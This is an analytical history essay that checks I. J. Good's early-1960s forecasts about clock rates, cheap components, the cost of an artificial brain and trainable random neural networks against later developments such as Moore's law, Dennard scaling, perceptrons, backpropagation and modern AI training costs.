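In his 1965 monograph, drafted in April 1963, Good wrote that by 1980 or so, pulse repetition frequencies of one billion a second "will surely have been attained in large computers". Engineers now call this frequency the clock rate, the number of basic steps a computer takes each second. Good's figure is again a million times a neuron's rate of a thousand pulses a second, but he now applied it to whole machines and wrote "surely" instead of "perhaps".

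Good's source was a long 1961 article by Kenneth Shoulders, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who wanted to carve circuits with electron beams. A year earlier, in *On Microelectronic Components, Interconnections, and System Fabrication*, Shoulders (1960) had proposed a switch in which electrons cross a tiny vacuum gap by quantum tunnelling, an effect that lets a particle pass a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. He estimated that the proposed device would switch in 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, so a signal could pass through ten switches in a row within a nanosecond, about fast enough for a computer with a billion steps a second. He also thought that one cubic inch might eventually hold 10¹¹ active components. Vacuum switches of this kind never became a commercial product.

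The NSA had already been trying to reach the same speed. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, the agency's director, General Ralph Canine, demanded a "thousand-megacycle machine" and won President Eisenhower's support for a five-year, $25 million programme called Lightning. Harvest, which the site identifies as that machine, was a separate IBM computer that ran far below a thousand megacycles. In *The Lightning Program*, Wigington complained that people kept talking about "the Lightning machine". Wigington thought the programme was too expensive for a single computer to justify, and that its real value lay in high-speed techniques the agency could use in many machines. Good may well have known of the target. He worked at GCHQ, the NSA's British partner, until 1959, and drafted the monograph while at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did codebreaking research for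 the NSA.

Clock rates rose much more slowly than he expected:

| Computer or processor | Year | Time per step | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 7090 | 1959 | 2,180 nanoseconds | 0.46 million |
| CDC 6600 | 1964 | 100 nanoseconds | 10 million |
| CDC 7600 | 1969 | 27.5 nanoseconds | 36 million |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | 12.5 nanoseconds | 80 million |
| Cray-2 | 1985 | 4.1 nanoseconds | 244 million |
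| Cray T90 | 1995 | 2.2 nanoseconds | 450 million |
| AMD Athlon and Intel Pentium III (desktop processors) | 2000 | 1 nanosecond | 1,000 million |
| IBM p690 (large server) | 2001 | 0.8 nanoseconds | 1,300 million |

In 1980 the fastest machine in this list, the Cray-1, fell short of Good's figure by a factor of 12.5. Large computers passed a billion steps a second in 2001, 38 years after the draft. Good had allowed 17 years, so the error ratio is 2.2. Desktop processors reached that speed in March 2000, which barely changes the ratio. Seymour Cray, who designed the CDC 6600, the 7600 and the first two Crays, planned a one-nanosecond clock for his Cray-4. It would have matched Good's figure fifteen years late, but his company went bankrupt in 1995 before finishing the machine.

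Past progress gave Good little reason to write "surely". The Pilot ACE, which the National Physical Laboratory developed from Turing's design, ran at a million pulses a second in 1950, and production computers still typically ran at that rate at the end of the decade. Computers became faster in those years mainly because they handled many digits at each step and had better memories. The CDC 6600 reached ten million pulses a second, but to get to a billion by 1980, engineers would have had to double the clock rate every 2.4 years. Each doubling took them 5.6 years on average.

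### Why a fast gate does not make an equally fast computer

The Cray-1's gates had a delay of about a nanosecond, but each of its steps took 12.5 nanoseconds. The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry *ECL (Emitter Coupled Logic), CDC, circa 1975* describes fast emitter-coupled chips in small, closely spaced packages, which makers such as CDC and Cray used. These firms therefore had nanosecond gates, but a single gate's delay accounted for only a small part of each Cray-1 step.

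Some of the parts' speed was lost because signals had to pass through gates in series. To add two numbers, for example, a computer has to carry from one digit to the next, so the signal passes through several gates before the answer is ready. The clock cannot tick again until the slowest chain of gates has finished. If that chain has eight gates and each takes a nanosecond, the step takes at least eight nanoseconds, even if the wires add no delay.

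Signals also take time to travel through wires. Light covers about a foot in a nanosecond, and a signal in a cable or on a circuit board travels at roughly half to two-thirds of that speed. Cray allowed no wire longer than four feet in the Cray-1, and arranged its cabinets in a C shape to keep the wires short. A signal took about six nanoseconds to travel four feet, half the machine's clock period.

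Fast signals are also harder to carry cleanly. When a voltage rises in one nanosecond, a wire more than a few inches long acts as a transmission line. The pulse can bounce off the far end and return as an echo, which another gate may mistake for a signal. Blood warned that MECL III needed carefully designed transmission lines in all but the smallest systems, and recommended circuit boards with several layers above 200 megahertz (million cycles a second). In 1971, three years after the nanosecond gate went on sale, Motorola brought out a slower family for large computers, MECL 10,000. Its gates took two nanoseconds, and its designers made the voltage change more gradually so that customers could use ordinary wiring.

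The third obstacle was heat. MECL 10,000 gates used less than half the power of MECL III gates, which mattered a lot in a machine with hundreds of thousands of them. The Cray-1 consumed about 115 kilowatts, and its builders had to run refrigerant through the frame. Spreading the gates out would have made them easier to cool but lengthened the wires.

The NSA's engineers understood this before Good wrote the monograph. *Lightning* attributes the 300-megacycle limit on components to capacitance and inductance, and adds that large assemblies have to run more slowly. Capacitance is the charge that a wire must take up before its voltage can change, and inductance is its opposition to sudden changes in current. Good made his two forecasts a little over four years apart and used the same ratio of a million in both. His forecast about parts came true on time, but his forecast about computers did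 not, because he assumed that a whole machine would run as fast as its components.

Engineers eventually avoided the wiring problem by putting an entire processor on one chip, where signals travel millimetres instead of feet. This is why a desktop processor reached a gigahertz before any of the large computers that had led the field for decades.

### Small and cheap

Good wrote, this time without a "perhaps", that very small units "will exist and will be inexpensive". In early 1959 transistors were small but not cheap. In the Computers and Automation survey, Raytheon offered transistors at about $2 to $8 each, and a fast silicon switching transistor from Sperry cost between $22 and $31.40. The same issue carried news of a memory for NASA that would hold more than 160,000 binary digits and cost nearly $100,000, or about 60 cents a digit.

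The integrated circuit, a single piece of silicon that contains many transistors and the connections between them, made parts cheap. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments made a working one in September 1958, three months before Good's lecture, but the company did not announce it until the following March. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor devised a version better suited to mass production in 1959.

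Engineers make computer chips by a process that resembles photographic printing. They coat a slice of silicon with a light-sensitive film, shine light on it through a patterned mask, and wash part of the film away. They then etch the uncovered areas or add impurities that change how the silicon conducts. Repeating these steps with different masks forms all the transistors on the slice together, and a layer of metal connects them. Processing a slice costs about the same whether the pattern is coarse or fine, so halving the length and width of each part gives four times as many transistors for little extra money.

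Computer makers adopted the new circuits quickly. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965: Mainframe Computers Employ ICs*, some of the earliest large computers to use them were RCA's Spectra 70 series of 1965 and machines that Burroughs and Scientific Data Systems announced in 1966. In 1970 Intel introduced a memory chip that stored 1,024 digits, with three transistors for each, and soon sold it for about a cent a digit. That was about a sixtieth of what NASA's memory had cost per digit, though NASA's was a complete unit and Intel's was a bare chip. A year later Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, had some 2,300 transistors on a chip of about a fiftieth of a square inch, well beyond the 10,000 logical elements per square inch that Rex Rice of IBM had expected in 1958. Good's forecast about the size of parts had come true by 1968, and his forecast about their price came true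 by then or within two or three years, depending on what counts as inexpensive.

Reliability is harder to judge, because Good gave no measure of it. In the same issue of the magazine, General Electric advertised a capacitor with a better than 99 per cent chance of surviving 44,000 hours, or five years. People lose about a tenth of their cortical neurons between the ages of 20 and 90, which is 0.7 per cent every five years, so that capacitor was already nearly as durable as a neuron. But a computer needs much more reliable parts than a brain does. If 1 per cent of a 7090's 50,000 transistors had failed every five years, one would have failed every three or four days, and a single failure could stop the machine. Good accepted in 1965 that the brain copes with unreliable neurons partly by having more of them than it needs. Integrated circuits made computers much more reliable by replacing thousands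 of soldered joints, and chips with billions of transistors now run for years without a fault.

### Moore's forecast

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild, published a forecast in the magazine *Electronics*, titled "Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits". He reasoned that the cost per component is lowest at some intermediate number of components per chip, because packaging and handling make up most of the price of a chip with very few, while a chip with too many is likely to be ruined by a flaw and thrown away. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965 and observed that it had roughly doubled every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

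The densest memory chips of 1975 and 1976 held some tens of thousands of components, about half of Moore's figure or somewhat more. He had predicted ten doublings, which was about one too many. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years, and this has held up well. The largest processor chips of 2024 had about 10¹¹ transistors, up from 50 components in 1965. That is 31 doublings, or one every 1.9 years.

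Moore and Good each made a ten-year forecast about components that turned out about right, but on different grounds. Moore had several years of data from his own industry and an economic reason for the trend to continue, since a company that moved to the new cheapest size could undercut one that did not. Good named a round number that he apparently took from what engineers thought possible. Readers could also check Moore's forecast every year but had to wait until 1968 to check Good's.

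### Why clock rates stopped rising

Clock rates nearly quadrupled between 2000 and 2004, when Intel sold a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.8 gigahertz. That October, Intel cancelled the 4-gigahertz model it had promised. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors reached about 6 gigahertz in short bursts, about 60 per cent faster, while the number of transistors on the largest chips had risen about 170-fold.

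The reason was heat again, and a short calculation shows why it became a problem when it did. The power a switching transistor uses is roughly

P = C·V²·f

where C is the capacitance that it has to charge, V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches each second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor k, and lower the voltage by k as well. The capacitance falls by k and V² falls by k², and the transistor can switch k times as fast. Its power therefore falls by k². But k² times as many transistors now fit in the same area, so each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out this rule in 1974, and for three decades it allowed manufacturers to make chips denser and faster without making them hotter.

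The rule depends on lowering the voltage. By about 2005 chips were down to around one volt, and at much lower voltages transistors would no longer switch off properly and would leak current even when idle. If V stays fixed while everything else shrinks as before, the power of each transistor no longer falls, and the heat per square millimetre rises by a factor of k², so halving the dimensions quadruples it. Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors but stopped raising the clock rate, and used the extra transistors to do more things at once. Good had already thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably need to work in parallel, though for a different reason.

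The forecast of a billion pulses a second came true only a few years before clock rates levelled off. If engineers had run into the voltage limit at a tenth of the speed, Good's forecast might never have come true, and no one could have predicted that from his reasoning.

### Very cold switches and tiny radios

In the monograph, Good deliberately left open what an ultraintelligent machine's parts would be made of, but he noted in passing that "cryogenics", meaning switches that work close to absolute zero, had the advantage of using little power. Dudley Buck of MIT had described the best-known kind, the cryotron, in 1956. Some metals lose all electrical resistance when cold enough and regain it in a strong enough magnetic field. In a cryotron, a current in one wire creates a field that restores the resistance of another, so the first wire controls the second. A current that flows without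 resistance produces no heat.

Buck also worked with Shoulders on printing very small circuits, and they had a paper on it at the Philadelphia computer conference two weeks before Good spoke at IBM. Buck died in 1959, aged 32. The Lightning programme supported research on cryotrons made from thin metal films, but researchers could not produce them reliably enough, and IBM gave up on cryotrons around 1965. It then spent years on a much faster cold switch, the Josephson junction, and abandoned that project in 1983. In 1999 a group at Stony Brook University in New York ran a superconducting flip-flop at 770 gigahertz, more than a hundred times the clock rate of any desktop processor since. But the whole computer would have had to sit in liquid helium, and each time cold switches came close to being practical, ordinary silicon had become faster and cheaper. Good was right that low power consumption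 would matter, since power consumption eventually held silicon back.

His most unusual idea about components was to connect artificial neurons by radio. Each would contain a "microminiature" transmitter and receiver with a range much shorter than the machine. Two neurons would be connected if they used the same or nearly the same frequency, and the closer the match, the stronger the connection. The machine would strengthen a connection in training by improving the tuning. Wiring billions of neurons with thousands of connections each looked hopeless in 1963, and radio would let a machine change its connections without rewiring.

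Size alone does not rule out connecting the units by radio. An aerial works badly if it is much smaller than the wavelength, but at 300 gigahertz, the top of the radio spectrum, the wavelength is only a millimetre. Five billion units a millimetre apart would fit in a cube with sides of 1.7 metres. The shortage of frequencies is a more serious problem. A channel that carries a billion pulses a second takes up about a gigahertz, so the entire radio spectrum has room for some 300 channels, and a neuron with thousands of synapses would need thousands to keep its neighbours' signals separate. At a neuron's own rate of a thousand pulses a second, there would be room for 300 million channels, but the machine would lose the millionfold speed advantage that made electronics attractive.

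Good suggested only that radio "might be useful" and gave no date, so there is no error to calculate. Researchers have since experimented with radio links inside and between chips, but nobody has built a large artificial neural network with them. Chip factories print the transistors and also the dozen or more layers of wires that connect them. A program can store the strength of a connection as a number in memory and change it at any time.

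## What an artificial brain would cost

Small, cheap parts mattered to Good because he expected an artificial brain to need a vast number of them. Between 1958 and 1963 he estimated the cost of such a machine three times. His estimates differ by a factor of up to a thousand, partly because he was not pricing the same thing each time.

### Three prices

In the IBM lecture, Good supposed that a machine capable of designing a better one might cost $100 million. He did not explain the figure. That sum would have bought about 34 IBM 7090s and was a thousand times the earlier grant for Rosenblatt's perceptron.

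In the 1962 essay he put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, according to Muehlhauser's (2016) study of past AI forecasts. The middle of that range is about $500 million. One unit in the exponent is a factor of ten, so the range runs from $50 million to $5 billion and includes the 1958 figure.

Good said he had put the cost as high as $500 million because the cortex had ten billion neurons with perhaps a hundred dendrites each. That is five cents per neuron, or a twentieth of a cent per dendrite. Nobody sold transistors that cheaply in 1962, so he must have been counting on much cheaper parts or far fewer of them. He added that he might have overestimated the cost, given how fast he expected electronic parts to be. If each part could replace a million neurons, he would have needed only ten thousand parts and could have spent $50,000 on each.

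The 1965 monograph gives by far the highest figure. Good wrote that with a hundred billion dollars "we might be able to simulate all the neurons of a ...", at ten dollars per artificial neuron. That would pay for ten billion neurons, his count for the whole brain. He added "and of a whole man", but he had earlier estimated that the entire nervous system has a hundred billion neurons, which would have cost a trillion dollars at the same price.

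Ten dollars is 200 times the price per neuron that the 1962 essay implied. But it was not extravagant for a unit with thousands of adjustable connections, since it works out to a cent or less per connection. Good did not expect anyone to pay the full sum, which is best read as the price of the most literal method, building one artificial cell for every real one.

### The keynes

Good based his valuation of an ultraintelligent machine on an estimate by the British economist C. F. Carter, who had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at £100 billion or more. Good turned this amount into a unit, the keynes. It was equal to $280 billion at the exchange rate of the time, more than three years of Britain's output.

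He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a megakeynes, a million times as much, because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. That is well over 100,000 times the world's output in 1963, and it makes sense only as the value of a very long future. But he doubted that anyone would raise more than a millikeynes, or $280 million, and thought even that might be difficult "without first building the machine!"

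On these figures, a millikeynes would be well spent on a one-in-a-billion chance of success. But Good was also unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, since it might make people redundant. If a megakeynes of harm is as likely as a megakeynes of benefit, the same arithmetic gives no reason to spend anything. The calculation depends almost entirely on the odds of a good outcome, which he did not estimate.

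His guess about funding was more useful. He expected that by about 1980, what people achieved by working closely with computers would encourage large grants. The grants came at roughly that time, though programs that imitated experts did more to attract them. Muehlhauser quotes an account of one such program, which configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Japan announced a ten-year plan for intelligent computers in 1981, and the US Defense Department responded with the Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion over the following decade. Adjusted for inflation, that is close to a millikeynes, so a government did provide the money in advance, but the programme did not produce the machine.

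Private investors behaved more as Good predicted. Microsoft had reportedly put about $3 billion into OpenAI by the end of 2022, again close to a millikeynes in today's money. It committed a reported $10 billion more in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT showed that the technology could be sold.

### The sums in today's money

The US consumer price index was 28.9 in 1958, 30.2 in 1962, 30.6 in 1963 and 333.9 in July 2026 (US Inflation Calculator, 2026), so prices have risen about elevenfold.

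| Sum | At the time | July 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 lecture: a machine able to design a better one | $100 million | $1.2 billion |
| 1962 essay: middle estimate | $500 million | $5.5 billion |
| 1962 essay: range | $50 million to $5 billion | $550 million to $55 billion |
| 1965 monograph: every neuron in the brain | $100 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| 1965 monograph: a millikeynes | $280 million | $3.1 billion |

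Adjusting for consumer price inflation understates how large these sums seemed at the time. A hundred billion dollars was about a sixth of US output in 1963, and a sixth of US output today is around $5 trillion.

### What developers pay now

Developers seldom publish their costs, so the best figures are outside estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The estimate covers electricity and a share of the price of the chips. Epoch AI had earlier found that the cost of the largest training runs grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2016. If that continued, one of the largest runs in late 2026 would cost between $1 billion and $2 billion.

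That is close to Good's 1958 figure, but the two aren't comparable, because Good was pricing the machine itself, whereas a training run uses the computers for some months and the developer still has them afterwards. The nearest equivalent is the whole installation on which a model is trained. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 specialised chips, had cost about $7 billion in hardware by March 2025. Good's middle estimate of 1962 is $5.5 billion in today's money, which differs from that by less than a third.

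Good's total was about right because two very large errors cancelled out. Most of the chips in Colossus have about 80 billion transistors each, which makes some 1.6 × 10¹⁶ in all, or over a million for each of the ten billion neurons he meant to replace. But each transistor cost less than a millionth of the 55 cents, in today's money, that he had allowed for a neuron. The errors cancelled because developers bought more parts as parts became cheaper, up to the limit of what investors would pay. A forecast of the machine's cost was therefore partly a forecast of the largest budget anyone would approve, and Good had a better idea of that than of how many parts the money would buy.

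Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. A server with eight recent Nvidia chips costs roughly half a million dollars. It can hold a model with a trillion adjustable numbers and answer many people at once. By that measure, Good's lowest price was a thousand times too high. A developer's total spending, however, is far more than the cost of one machine. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and another $2 billion on running its models for customers. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments and unreleased models, whereas Good's price included no failed attempts.

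Data centres cost even more. One that draws a gigawatt of power costs about $50 billion, including its chips, and in January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on such sites over four years. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested about $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres. At that rate they would spend Good's $1.1 trillion in under three years, although he had doubted that anyone would raise even a three-hundredth of it. But these sites serve hundreds of millions of customers, so their cost is that of a whole industry rather than of a single artificial brain.

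Good also left out the cost of education, because he expected an instructor to teach the machine much as one teaches a child. He wrote that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, which is nearly 400 a day for seventy years. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. At twenty tokens per statement, that is 75,000 times Good's limit for a lifetime. The training is done by computers rather than an instructor, and much of the money spent on a training run pays for the computing needed to process the text.

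### Counting neurons again

The brain estimates Good relied on have also changed. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted the cells in four men's brains by a new method. Earlier anatomists had counted cells in thin slices and scaled up the counts, which works badly because neurons are packed far more densely in some regions than in others. Azevedo's group dissolved the tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remained, stirred the liquid until it was uniform, and counted the nuclei in small samples. They used a stain to identify the nuclei that came from neurons.

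| | Good's figure | Modern figure |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the cortex | 5 billion (10 billion in 1962) | 16 billion |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 10 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons in the nervous system | 100 billion | about 87 billion |
| Synapses per cortical neuron | thousands | about 7,000 |

Good's total for the nervous system was nearly right, but he put nine-tenths of the neurons outside the brain, when almost all of them are inside it. Most of the neurons missing from his count for the brain are tiny cells in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. At ten dollars each, artificial versions of the brain's 86 billion neurons would have cost $860 billion in 1963.

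His estimate of "thousands" of synapses per cell has held up. The figure of 300,000 he heard from a conference speaker is about forty times too high for an average cell in the cortex, though the largest cells in the cerebellum have well over 100,000.

### Transistors and parameters are not neurons

A modern model's parameters are its closest equivalent to synapses, since each is an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. Good's figures of ten billion neurons with a hundred dendrites each happen to give the same total. The cortex has about a hundred trillion synapses, a hundred times Kimi K2's parameter count.

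This does not show that the model is a hundredth of a brain, because a synapse does more than a parameter. A synapse stores a connection's strength, applies it to passing signals and keeps changing throughout life. A parameter is a number in memory, normally fixed once training ends, and separate circuits fetch it and do the multiplying. A circuit that multiplies two numbers may need thousands of transistors, but it processes many parameters one after another. Counting transistors therefore measures the hardware and counting parameters measures what the hardware stores, whereas a neuron combines the two.

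Comparisons with animals give another reason not to rely on neuron counts. Good had read that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one, and remarked that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. A later count found that the long-finned pilot whale has about twice as many neurons in its cortex as a person, but nobody has found a matching difference in intellect.

Brains and computers can also be compared by how much calculation they do in a second. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, published a report on the computing power needed to match the brain, and one of its methods gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ arithmetical operations a second. The range is wide because nobody knows how much of a neuron's detail matters. A single Nvidia chip of the kind used in Colossus performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and sold for about $30,000. According to the report, it is easier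 to show that a given amount of computing is enough than to show that the brain's work requires that much.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar estimate in 1998, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He put the brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. The most powerful supercomputers then ran at a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. At that rate, a machine to match the brain would have cost very roughly $700 million, or about $130 million in 1962 dollars, which is within Good's range. Moravec did not expect anyone to use such a machine for AI while people were plentiful and cheap, much as Bowden had argued in 1962. His figure works out to only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one. It assumes that a program can do the brain's work without copying its cells, while the $100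 billion price assumes that the cells must be copied.

### Turing's billion digits

Turing had stated his forecast in terms of storage capacity, not neurons or prices. In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", he wrote that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to do well at his imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers.

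Turing noted that estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end and thought that only a small part was used for the higher kinds of thinking, while most of the rest was probably used to retain visual impressions. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ digits. He considered 10⁷ digits practicable even with the techniques of 1950, so his forecast of 10⁹ required a hundredfold increase in half a century.

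Engineers easily passed Turing's figure of 10⁹ binary digits. The Cray-2 of 1985 had a main memory of about 17 billion binary digits, so the error ratio is at most 0.7. In 2000, an ordinary desktop computer with 128 megabytes of memory had almost exactly Turing's figure, and its hard disk held about a hundred times as much. ASCI White, the fastest supercomputer that year, had about 50,000 times Turing's figure in main memory alone.

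But Turing's figure was mainly a claim about how much storage would be enough, and it seems to have been far too low. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At 16 binary digits each, they take up 2.8 × 10¹² digits, nearly 3,000 times Turing's figure. Language models small enough to fit into 10⁹ digits can write fluent sentences, but they store little knowledge and their arguments soon become incoherent. Researchers keep improving small models, so a billion digits may yet be enough, but in 2000 no one knew how to write such a program for a machine of any size.

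## Neural networks trained by reward

Good thought people could build an intelligent machine without writing its whole program. In the IBM lecture he described two approaches. Programmers can analyse an activity, such as proving theorems, until they can write rules for it, or engineers can copy the structure of the brain, perhaps without understanding it. Good acknowledged that most researchers were writing rules, and the programs he admired had come from that work. He still expected the best machines to rely on artificial neural networks, which consist of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, whose connections change with training.

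### A network left partly to chance

In his January 1958 lecture, Good called a machine made largely of partially random networks a "P.R.N. machine". He defined a partially random network as one whose design is left partly to chance. Only the design has to be random, so the machine may behave quite predictably once the design is fixed.

Good concluded that much of the cortex's local wiring at birth was probably random. Identical twins have different fingerprints, so genes do not determine every detail of the body, and the cortex is far more complicated than a fingerprint. He also thought random wiring could help engineers. A large enough random network would contain every smaller network they might need, whereas an orderly design might exclude some. Random wiring would also spare designers some decisions they did not know how to make. If they generated the wiring from pseudo-random numbers,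 which a computer produces by a fixed rule, every copy of the machine would start out the same.

The operator would then train the machine. After a correct judgment, the operator might pour a chemical over it that lowered the firing thresholds of the neurons it had just used. After a wrong one, the operator might pour on an antidote that raised them. A machine that kept failing, even after a few fresh starts, would count as "delinquent", and engineers would change its number of neurons or connections. In the 1962 essay, Good compared the training to a baby's. The instructor would begin with demonstrations, rewards and punishments, and later add talking.

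An ordinary computer connected to the network would do the parts of thinking that people had completely analysed. Good thought this division of labour would roughly match the one between the conscious and unconscious minds.

### The perceptron

Good's main example of an artificial network was the perceptron. Its inventor, Rosenblatt, argued in *The Perceptron* (1958) that the brain may never store images of what it sees. On this view, a memory is a set of new pathways that makes a particular response more likely.

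A perceptron has three groups of units. The sensory points form a small artificial retina, and each is either on or off. Random connections lead from them to the association units, and some of these connections excite a unit while others inhibit it. Each association unit feeds a response unit, and in the simplest version there are two response units, of which the one with the larger total input wins. If x of the active sensory points excite an association unit and y inhibit it, its output is

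(x − y)·v

where v is the unit's adjustable "value". To reinforce a response, the trainer raises the value of the active units that feed it.

Suppose there are four sensory points in a row. The trainer wants response 1 when the two on the left (points 1 and 2) light up, and response 2 when the two on the right (points 3 and 4) do. Chance has produced these connections:

| Association unit | Excited by points | Inhibited by point | Feeds response | x − y for left pattern | x − y for right pattern |
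|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1, 2, 3 | none | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every value starts at 1. The left pattern gives response 1 a total of 3 and response 2 a total of 4, so the machine gets it wrong. The trainer reinforces response 1, which raises the values of A and B to 1.5. The left pattern now gives 4.5 against 4 and the right pattern gives 1.5 against 3, so the machine gets both correct.

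This machine has not learned much. If only point 3 lights up, response 1 wins by 3 to 2, even though the point is on the right. Good thought that a perceptron with very many association units might do better with squares and circles, because a new square would cover nearly the same area as at least one square it was trained on. But he had found no proper report of the experiments, only a "rumour" that a perceptron could tell the two shapes apart.

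Good also doubted the mathematics. Rosenblatt wanted to prove that certain perceptrons would tend towards states in which they separated classes of patterns usefully. Two colleagues told Good that Rosenblatt had said at a symposium in November 1958 that his new work replaced his earlier work. They also told him that the new work was incorrect too. Good therefore saw no point in quoting the theorems, but he still thought it reasonable to look for such results, since correct ones would save a great deal of experiment.

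He was right about that. By 1962 the mathematician Albert Novikoff had proved that a simple training rule, which changes the adjustable strengths only after a mistake, will find a setting that sorts all the training patterns correctly if one exists. The rule makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, where R is the length of the longest pattern, treated as a vector, and γ is the margin by which the best setting separates the two classes. The theorem doesn't apply when no such setting exists.

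### The twenty years to January 1978

In January 1958, Good guessed that P.R.N. machines would achieve "some very striking successes" during the next twenty years. In the second part of the lecture in Computers and Automation, he added more cautiously that within the same period such a machine, or more likely one combined with an ordinary computer, "may" be making probability judgments in a way that people understood little better than they understand human judgment.

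Rosenblatt's group demonstrated the Mark I Perceptron in 1960. It had 400 photocells wired partly at random to 512 association units, and electric motors turned knobs to adjust the connection strengths. It learned to recognise letters. Rosenblatt (1962) regarded a perceptron mainly as a model of the brain and secondarily as a device for recognising patterns. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff at Stanford devised a training rule in 1960 that proved more useful, and engineers later used it in modems and telephone echo cancellers. But those devices had regular wiring, so they were not P.R.N. machines.

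In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book, *Perceptrons*, about what such machines could not do. The best-known example is the "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a unit with inputs x₁ and x₂ fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is at least θ. To compute the exclusive or, it must not fire when both inputs are off, so θ is greater than 0. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ are each at least θ. Then w₁ + w₂ is at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the unit also wrongly fires when both inputs are on. This holds for any weights and threshold, so training cannot fix it.

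An extra unit that detects when both inputs are on would solve this problem, and a perceptron's random wiring might provide one by chance. Minsky and Papert therefore also studied perceptrons whose association units each receive input from a limited number of points. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter in an online history of the subject, explains that such a machine cannot determine whether a figure is in one piece. It also cannot determine whether the number of lit points is odd or even unless it examines all the points together. The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* adds that a simple perceptron could distinguish a square from a triangle but not a T from a C.

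Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Papert (1988) later wrote that it had shown only that networks with one trainable layer have serious limitations. He told the story as a fairy tale about two sisters. In the part that appears in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, the sister who builds models from computer programs wants to keep the US Defense Department's research money for herself.

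Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes the dispute as closing against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopening in the late 1980s. He argues that the winning side's technical superiority results from such a closure and cannot explain it. This is partly convincing, because nobody had proved that networks with several trainable layers would fail. But supporters of these networks had no good method of training those layers, and their computers were very slow. The fastest computer of 1969, the CDC 7600, would have needed about 1,500 years to do the training that made neural networks famous in 2012. More money in the 1970s would probably not have produced a very striking success by January 1978, and Good's forecast failed.

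### Several trainable layers

The missing method was backpropagation. It measures the error E in a network's output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection strength w contributed, and changes every strength a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = old w − η·(∂E/∂w)

Here ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error grows as w increases, and η sets the size of the step. Paul Werbos described the idea for neural networks in his 1974 Harvard thesis, four years before Good's deadline, but few people noticed. It became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that the inner layers of a network could learn useful features this way.

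American banks began using neural networks to read cheques in 1996, and within a few years the networks were reading more than a tenth of all US cheques. But neural networks were still only one of several specialities in the early 2010s, when AI researchers were spread over about a dozen conferences, according to Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. In 2012 a network from Hinton's group at Toronto won a contest to recognise photographs. Its top five guesses left out the correct label for 15 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry. Within a few years neural networks had become the main approach in most of AI.

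If reading cheques counts as a very striking success, it took 38 years instead of the forecast 20, an error ratio of 1.9. Using 2012 as the date of success gives a ratio of 2.7, which is fairer because few people outside banking noticed the cheque reading. The forecast about judgments that people cannot follow was late by at least as much. Researchers can read every number in a modern network but often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer.

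It is debatable whether these are P.R.N. machines, because their designers plan the wiring in detail and randomness mainly affects the connections' starting strengths, which are set with pseudo-random numbers. But Good's argument for randomness has held up surprisingly well. In 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues took a large network for recognising pictures, left all its connection strengths at their random starting values, and searched for connections to delete. The remaining network was as accurate as a somewhat larger one trained normally.

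### Reward and punishment

Developers now train chatbots in stages that roughly match Good's 1962 description. The network first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. People then give it examples of good answers, much like Good's demonstrations. Finally, it produces its own answers, and a training program strengthens whatever tends to score highly. In 2022 OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 this way, using scores based on people's preferences. People preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had more than a hundred times as many.

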